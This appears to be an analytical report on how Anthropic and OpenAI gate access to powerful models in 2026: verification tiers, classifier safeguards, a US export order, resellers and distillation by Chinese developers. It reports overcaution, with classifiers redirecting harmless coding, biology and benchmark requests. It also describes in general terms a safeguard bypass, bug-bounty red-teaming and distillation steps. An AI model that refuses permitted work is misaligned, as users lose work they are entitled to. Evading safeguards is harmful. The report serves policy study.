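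OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak and divides it into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for more advanced security testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, access depends on the model as well as the tier. For example, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red to get the same reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red. This arrangement closely resembles a license file, which lists the features and versions a customer may use.

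| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider checks | Identity or business registration, security work, account security and, for higher tiers, professional evidence | Identity, trustworthiness, cybersecurity capabilities and intended use |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI |
| What it logs | Requests and answers by default, with exemptions for some organizations | Depends on the customer's data agreement, since approval does not include an exemption from retention |
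| How access can end | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it for policy violations, and exceeding the user limit suspends it | Accounts that miss security requirements return to standard access, and OpenAI can retire a model |

Anthropic limits how many people an organization can have approved, whereas a floating license limits how many can use a tool at the same time. Anthropic's penalty for exceeding the limit is also harsher. An organization that exceeds its limit in the developer console loses special access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra users. When the design firm's fifth engineer asks for a seat in a timing tool, the license server refuses only her request.

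The API keys are short-lived too. An API key is a password that a customer's software sends with each request to a model. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. Anthropic can withdraw access before a key expires, because it checks each request on servers it controls. The short life of a key mainly limits the damage if somebody steals it.

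OpenAI has tightened its account security for the same reason. From September 1, individual members had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored in a physical device, or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who lose special access can still use ChatGPT, whereas a chip designer whose last license key expires cannot use the design software at all.

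#### What customers have to reveal

In June, Anthropic began retaining all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business traffic. A chip company that keeps its designs on an isolated network would find this hard to accept. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety, not for training, and to log every time a person looked at it. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, warned that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility".

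Anthropic has since developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Automated monitoring continues, but the customer's staff do any human review by default. This should make the models acceptable to more companies with valuable secrets, but a customer may be the first to examine evidence of its own misuse. The system was not yet generally available in early December, and some customers could use Fable without data retention in the meantime.

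### Harmless requests that the safeguards caught

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards redirected requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This average doesn't show how redirections were distributed among users. Because the classifiers target particular subjects, security workers and biologists probably had requests redirected in far more of their sessions than most users did.

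The fallback rate was also much higher on some tests, reaching 100 percent on ProgramBench, a programming test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their requests or sent them to Opus 4.8. In July, some users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

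Biologists had the most reason to complain. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch because narrower classifiers would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a new classifier had reduced biology-related redirections by about 85 percent in testing. People could now ask Fable to explain a lab result or help with a biology course. Professional researchers gained much less, since Fable still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

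The cyber safeguards changed in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports an average of about 60 percent fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Part of this drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for security flaws, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 still passed requests for exploits and penetration tests to Opus models.

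Anthropic's own test results show how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. paddo points out that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a gap of only 0.7 points between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific work. Because the two tests cover different work, the smaller gap does not show that the classifiers improved.

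Verification helps some people whom the classifiers block. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a defensive researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, is less satisfied. He compares verification to the extra checks that banks apply to high-risk customers and wonders whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself from liability. Anthropic could want both, but the speed and accuracy of its decision matter more to a blocked researcher than its motive.

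The safeguards also had to catch people trying to evade them. Anthropic ran a bug bounty that rewarded outside testers for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no general method for defeating Fable 5's safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic does not expect to prevent such methods completely, but hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attacker first.

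### What the providers gain

Chip design vendors charge for the features that a key unlocks, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that providers bill by). Both prices fell with version 5.2, to $8 and $40. Anthropic therefore earns no premium when it lifts a safeguard, and it also has to review applicants.

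Equal prices remove one reason to approve a doubtful customer, but not all of them. A security company that keeps getting answers from a weaker model may switch to a competitor, so a provider can gain a large account by approving it. Cadence's managers had a similar worry about the Chinese military university. OpenAI, however, tells customers that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access to Daybreak. A single serious attack by an approved customer could also cost a provider far more than the account was worth.

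The classifiers' main commercial value to Anthropic is that they made a public release possible. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and without strong safeguards the company could have sold it only to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* similarly notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from powerful models while keeping the most dangerous abilities away from attackers.

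Providers have also subsidized vetted use. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to the organizations testing Mythos Preview and later $35 million for securing open-source software. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits. These subsidies help defenders who could not otherwise afford the models and may also make them long-term customers.

A more awkward conflict arises when a provider competes with the companies it vets. On August 21, Mythos 5 was available in Anthropic's Claude Security but not yet in its partners' security products. That month, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described results the company had obtained with its Mythos and Opus models, while Anthropic blocked life science research in its most capable public model. There were safety reasons for Anthropic to start with its own products and staff, whom it could supervise closely, but outside companies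 could not get the same head start, however careful they were. Anthropic began enrolling outside life scientists around September, in partnership with the US government.

### Who gets to defend themselves

The case for a narrow release is that it gives a few trusted organizations time to use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers find them. Their fixes also protect people who never get access to the model, such as anyone who installs an updated browser. When Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, it argued in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

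But the head start was short. In April, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the two performed similarly. A few weeks may be enough to fix the worst flaws in a browser, but hospitals and small manufacturers often take longer to install the fixes.

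OpenAI argues for broad verified access on the grounds that attackers will eventually get capable models from somewhere, including published weights, so a small hospital's security team needs good tools as much as a large bank's does. The company objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised to use clear, objective criteria. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. However, a broad program is harder to supervise, and attackers could try to steal any of the approved accounts.

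Critics can fairly say that Anthropic and OpenAI pick winners. Organizations lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview for two months before it expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. Security companies now compete partly on whether they have access to the best models, and AI companies help decide who gets it. OpenAI's current criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is much more subjective than a passport check.

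Anthropic's criteria leave even more to judgment. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities, and the risk that a government could demand access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, given how a military university obtained Cadence's tools, but a small foreign company may struggle to address them. Existing Glasswing members, by contrast, moved into the top tier without a new review for current models. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

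The two companies' programs are now more alike than in April. Both let individuals apply for defensive work and reserve the most permissive access for organizations. One practical difference is that Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only American organizations could use it.

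## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company an is-informed letter saying that it needed a government license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably identify its foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department had used the same kind of letter in 2025 to cut off chip design software for China. Chip designers kept working then because they had copies of the software on their own servers, but Anthropic's customers had no copies of the models and lost access when the company switched them off.

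### Eighteen days of controls

Shortly before the export order, an executive order of June 2 had invited AI developers to show officials new models up to 30 days before release. It also ruled out mandatory licensing, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes.

Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model after learning of a problem. Both accounts could be true if officials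 approved the launch and then changed their minds.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic employees. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Anthropic could apply for licenses through the usual BIS website and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

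The administration acted because another company had reported a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer's safeguards are perfect, so recalling models over a single narrow failure would stop almost all new releases by leading developers.

More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government that weekend to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when a third letter withdrew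 the requirement for both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, while Anthropic was still restoring partners' access to Mythos 5 in stages.

Some accounts get these dates wrong. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, puts the first two letters one week apart but gives dates that are two weeks apart. HSF Kramer says Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April, when only the earlier Mythos Preview existed. S&P Global (2026) still described the restriction as partially reversed in mid-July, after the controls had ended. The controls lasted 18 days, which matches the count in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days.

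### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. An AI provider usually doesn't know which of its users are foreign persons. An internet address suggests where a request comes from and a payment card shows who is paying, but neither would show that a user in Ohio is a foreign student or that a user in Paris is American.

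Suppose the small design firm is in California, and two of its five engineers are foreign nationals on temporary visas. All five use Fable through the same company account. Anthropic could lawfully serve the other three, but it sees all five engineers' requests as coming from one customer. A license server could not have sorted them by nationality either.

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it could not verify nationality in real time. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply, a deadline that Anthropic's statements do not mention. Either way, Anthropic had no time to collect documents from what it described as hundreds of millions of people, but it could turn off a model on its own servers that evening. Locking out Americans would annoy customers, but that was a smaller risk than letting even one foreign user through, which might have been a crime.

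Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make Americans feel the burden of the order, but Anthropic's practical explanation is enough to account for the shutdown.

Anthropic had vetted every organization that used Mythos 5, which should have made the model easier to handle, but those organizations also employ foreign nationals. The June 26 exemption solved this problem by naming organizations and covering everyone who worked for them, a condition a provider can check.

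During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order. If Anthropic builds a system to check users' nationality, Americans could keep access to the models under a future order, but they would have to prove that they are American.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the reported method and says it now blocks that method in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

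It is unclear how much this improved safety. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack. It also said that government researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extremely strong. If that account is accurate, the original safeguards can hardly have been the whole problem. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment.

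The company also made promises about future models:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and let them test the fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
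- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for the industry.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's June 26 letter cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail. This commitment may have mattered more to him than the classifier, because it gives officials a say before the next launch. The passage of time may also have mattered, since an official had told Axios on June 12 that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

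Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. They propose rating a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the method behind the June order would score low on at least the first criterion. But the scale would bind the government only if officials agreed to use it.

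### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS can require an export license only when something is exported. There was little doubt that chip design software met this condition in 2025, because a customer who downloads a program receives a copy, and section 734.19 treats a new license key like the program it unlocks. It is less clear that providing access to Fable is an export, since the user receives only an answer to a request and the weights stay on the provider's servers.

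Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself. But controlling only the weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly stop Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them, and some of those employees might be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

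The provider clearly sends a model's answer to the user, so the answer could count as an export if it contains controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer explaining how to build such a tool might need a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's order named the two models but did not identify any such answers or the controlled items they would help with. Treating such answers as exports would also not cover the design firm's request for a chip test program.

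To cover everyone, the government needed to treat access itself as an export. Several official documents point the other way:

- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no software technology or source code. All three were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown.
- In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. The ban on sharing the models with foreigners inside the United States depended on there being a release.
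- In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reported. If BIS already had this power, it is hard to see why Congress would need to grant it.

The last argument is weaker than the others, since lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

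The government's best reply is probably the risk of distillation. A foreign laboratory that sends a model enough requests may be able to copy some of its abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has itself warned about this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version as a deemed export. By that reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not make every chat a deemed export.

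The government could also point to a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which Lutnick partly based the order. The provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before, so its limits are untested. But the power the provision gives to control a technology does not settle what counts as exporting it.

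His other authority was a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had warned in 2025 that giving Chinese customers access to advanced chips for training AI could require a license under related provisions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That warning gives the government some precedent for regulating remote use, but it concerned particular countries, while the June order extended to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

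The Treasury Department might have had an easier time restricting access to the models. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, because sanctions law regulates transactions as well as exports. According to Harvard Law Review, using sanctions law probably would not have saved the order, since that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

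Under the published rules, the government seems to have had a good case for restricting who handles the models' weights but a weak one for restricting who sends requests to the models. No court appears to have ruled on the question. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

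#### Rules since June

When the order was withdrawn, Lutnick announced that a license was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He thus still assumed that BIS had the authority to require one.

The rule on remote access to chips that took effect on November 19 takes a more cautious legal approach. It requires a license to supply advanced chips when the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule treats the chip as the export and remote use only as the reason for controlling it. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the subject as access to chips and servers in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). None of the four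 main changes listed by Morrison Foerster concerns ordinary use of a hosted model.

The same rule formally removed 4E091, the unenforced export classification for closed model weights. That left BIS without a standing control written for model weights, though it could still send another private letter like the one it had used five months earlier to restrict two entire models.

### The 2025 and 2026 letters compared

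| | Chip design software, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Is-informed letters to three vendors about software already on the control list | One is-informed letter to one developer about two models, backed by an untested power over emerging technologies |
| Speed | Some downloads blocked within six days, and keys left to expire | All access ended the same evening |
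| What users kept | Installed tools with valid keys | Anthropic's other models |
| Precision | Customers in China, and Chinese military users anywhere | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice |
| Collateral harm | Civilian Chinese customers lost updates and support, and vendors lost sales | Americans and allies lost the models, including people defending computer systems |
| Duration | 40 days for Cadence and Siemens, 34 for Synopsys | 18 days, or 14 for the organizations exempted first |
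| Route to reversal | A trade agreement between governments | Talks with the provider, a new classifier and promises about future releases |

BIS used is-informed letters in both 2025 and 2026, but much more aggressively in 2026. These letters usually concern dealings with specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The 2025 letters already covered a whole country. The June 2026 order covered the citizens of every country except the United States, and it applied to products that had not previously needed a license.

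Neither kind of letter requires much consultation within the government. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the June order and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review license applications, so BIS can impose a ban by letter faster than it can grant an exception through the ordinary process.

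The largest difference was that the June order ended all access to both models on the first day, while a refusal to renew license keys would have stopped only the licenses that expired. If chip design vendors had refused to renew keys for 18 days, about 4.9 percent of one-year licenses and 1.6 percent of three-year licenses would have expired, on the same assumptions as for the 2025 cut-off. Suppose the small design firm uses Fable to write test programs and a timing tool to check its circuits. On June 13 its engineers cannot open Fable, but the timing tool starts as usual, and would even if its vendor had received an export letter the day before.

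A government worried about an immediate danger would prefer to deal with a hosted model, because access can be cut off at once. If Mythos really could have helped a hostile intelligence service that week, letting access lapse over a year would have been useless. A chip design vendor's customer has months before its license keys expire to finish a project, look for another supplier or wait for the politics to change.

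The 2025 letters were more precise mainly because they depended on customers' location, which is easier to check than nationality. A vendor knows its customers' addresses and issues keys for particular servers, so it can usually tell which customers are in China, though CSCC's false address shows how this can fail. Hosted access let Anthropic shut off the models quickly, but the order's wording made the shutdown indiscriminate. Cadence would have had the same problem if BIS had told it to refuse every engineer of foreign nationality in the world.

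The order also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. American companies that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access along with everyone else. Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber defenses of allied countries. By contrast, the 2025 restrictions on chip design software let American chip designers keep working as before.

Hosting then helped Anthropic restore access. Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of Fable for every user at once, without anyone having to install anything. It could also reopen Mythos to a list of organizations before restoring the remaining access. Chip design vendors could not have ended the 2025 ban by changing their products, because the dispute was about minerals and trade as much as software.

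The complete shutdown may have led to a quicker settlement because it was so severe. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly, and Rozenshtein thought the government did too, because a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. Expiring keys create less pressure in the first month. But two cases are too few to separate this effect from the different aims of the negotiations. The 2025 talks were between two governments with many other disputes, while Anthropic faced a specific complaint that it could try to fix.

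The cases also provide little evidence about whether either kind of control works over a longer period. Both bans ended within weeks, before most chip design keys would have expired and before many AI users would have switched to another model for good. There is no public evidence that either ban kept a foreign military from doing anything. The vendors and Anthropic obeyed their letters at once. A provider outside American jurisdiction might not have, and no provider could have switched off weights it had already published.

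### Depending on access that can end at once

The order made a theoretical weakness of hosted AI a practical problem for foreign customers. Legion said the loss of Fable had seriously disrupted its Canadian teams, according to HSF Kramer. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya described reliance on a foreign technology company as a "single point of failure" that neither British organizations nor their government control. It pointed out that a dispute inside the United States is enough to cause such a failure, even if the United States is not hostile to Britain.

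The order left Anthropic's older models available, so most customers could keep working, though with less capable models. The older models would not help a company whose product depended on something only Fable could do, and a broader order could have covered them too. A customer can prepare by testing its work on a second provider's model, preferably one in another country, or by keeping a model with published weights on its own machines. Chip designers have fewer options because changing tools mid-design is so difficult.

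If many foreign customers take these precautions, the next American order will hurt them less and achieve less. Chinese chip designers had a similar reason to try domestic tools after 2025. Empyrean's software sales suggest that a short scare does not make many customers switch. But an AI user can add a second model far more cheaply than a chip company can add a second set of design tools.

The threat of an order can also restrict access, even if no order is issued. On June 26, the day Lutnick exempted the first Mythos users, another AI developer began releasing its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The company called this a short-term step toward wider availability. In his July testimony, Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. Representative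 Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to all companies.

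## Resold access and distillation, 2025 to 2026

The June 2026 order showed that a provider can shut off a hosted model for everyone in an evening. Excluding a few users while serving the rest is harder. Even without a copy of the weights, excluded users can buy access through somebody else's account, or get some of the model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers.

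### Buying through an intermediary

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers meet some of the demand by opening accounts and selling access to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

If the small design firm is in China and pays such a reseller, it gets answers from Claude, but Anthropic's records show only the reseller's account. Similarly, the Chinese military university appeared in Cadence's records under the name CSCC, with a false address.

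However, CSCC needed far more help than a reseller, which needs only a working login. Cadence employees had to deliver machines to the campus, and some of them knew who the customer was, whereas Anthropic describes itself as the victim of fraud. Anthropic can also end a reseller's access without waiting for a key to expire, but it found that when it banned one account, another took its place.

Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, according to US security agencies. This is more like paying for four seats and letting eight engineers use the software at once. A license server can block the fifth engineer, but an AI provider has to infer sharing from heavy use.

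Resold access is useful to criminals as well as competitors. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

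The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. Closing every resold account would therefore reduce these attacks by an unknown amount, since some attackers could switch to a model they had downloaded.

### What distillation produces

Suppose the design firm wants its own model for writing chip test programs. In simplified form, it would:

1. Send a hosted model several thousand programming tasks and save the answers.
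2. Run the resulting programs and discard those that fail.
3. Download a published model and fine-tune it on the remaining examples.
4. Run the tuned model on its own computers.

The provider can close the firm's account at any time, but the firm already has the answers after the first step, and after the third it has a model that no longer depends on the provider.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained the Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction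 was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

A company that counterfeits a license key gets the vendor's own program, with all the features the key unlocks. Distillation produces a different model, which may be good at the chosen tasks and much weaker at others. Distillation is closer to developing a substitute for American chip design tools, as Empyrean does. But Empyrean has to write its layout software itself, whereas an AI developer can use a competitor's product to generate part of its training data.

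The developer of a distilled model can also publish its weights, so an ability may spread to people who never had an account with the original provider. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. This is plausible, since training on a model's answers does not copy the classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers, but the company published no tests of the distilled models.

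### What providers and governments have disclosed

Suspicions about distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. Google later reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures on February 23, 2026. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

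| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |

That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for one busy programmer. Anthropic recognized the campaigns by similarities across many accounts. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

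Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, while Synopsys took about two years to notice the alleged misuse in the Ubiquiti case. An AI provider has an advantage over a chip design vendor because it sees the content of each request. MiniMax still collected millions of answers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

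On April 23, White House official Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department sent American diplomats a cable asking them to raise the matter with other governments.

#### The September advisory

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the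 distilled data.

The agencies named the American models that each company had supposedly used, but some of the dates conflict. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies gave.

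The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed an account to use it. These problems make the list an unreliable record of which restrictions the companies broke, but they do not refute the main accusation, which matches Anthropic's earlier account of three of the companies.

The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. This claim is more worrying for providers because Fable 5 had classifiers against distillation from its launch in June. If the claim is true, those classifiers did not stop Moonshot from getting useful material. The agencies did not say how many exchanges were involved, so it is unclear how much the classifiers blocked.

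Chinese military researchers also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### The Chinese replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations in February. Chinese officials answered the September advisory within a day, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. According to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, the ministry had not disputed any of the specific allegations, and neither had the companies, as far as was publicly known.

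On September 9, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies.

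Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The comparison with American companies is weaker because many Chinese developers publish their weights and invite others to use them. Anthropic had closed its service to Chinese companies, and the accused companies allegedly used false accounts to gain access.

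### How much distillation explains

The US agencies described distillation as the "core" of the six companies' AI development. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

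The number of exchanges does not measure how much they helped, because a few well-chosen answers may improve a model more than a million ordinary ones. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted. It may have relied more on other providers, or have needed little outside help. Training the same model with and without answers from American models would be a good test, but none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

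If distillation lets Chinese developers make progress with less computing power, it weakens export controls on chips, as AsiaOne suggests. Anthropic argues instead that large-scale distillation still takes advanced chips, and that people who don't know about it wrongly treat Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. Both effects are possible, because American servers produce the answers but the Chinese developer still has to train a model on them. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in people accepting its interpretation.

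### Countermeasures and their effects

Besides its ban on Chinese customers, Anthropic has described four kinds of countermeasure:

- It uses classifiers and comparisons of account behavior to look for distillation, and closes accounts that break its rules.
- It has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which fraudulent users had exploited most often.
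- It shares signs of suspicious activity with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.
- It is developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training competitors.

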